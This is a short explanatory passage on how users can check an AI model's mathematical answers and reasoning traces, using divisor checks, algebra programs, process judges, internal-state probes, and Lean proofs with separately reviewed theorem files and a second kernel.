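The number of checks in a reasoning trace is a poor guide to how far to trust the answer. A user who can see the trace should consider whether each important check would have come out differently if the answer had been wrong. Noting that 35 is odd, as the number of divisors of a square must be, would not expose the error, but listing the divisors would. An algebra program can test the equations. The user should also ask for a finished solution with every step justified and give it to a process judge, preferably one that has been shown to pass few wrong solutions to problems of similar difficulty. A probe of the model's internal state might help someone with access to it,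 but existing probes are better at recognising hard questions than wrong answers.

For a full proof, the user should ask for a Lean version with the theorem and its definitions in a separate file, a list of the axioms it uses, and confirmation that a second kernel accepts it. Someone who understands the subject then needs to read the file containing the theorem and definitions. This can take seconds for a numerical answer, because the formal statement may be a single line, such as "3,600 has 45 divisors". If the proof exists only in ordinary prose, a good judge's approval is useful, but an expert should still read the proof when the result is hard and important.
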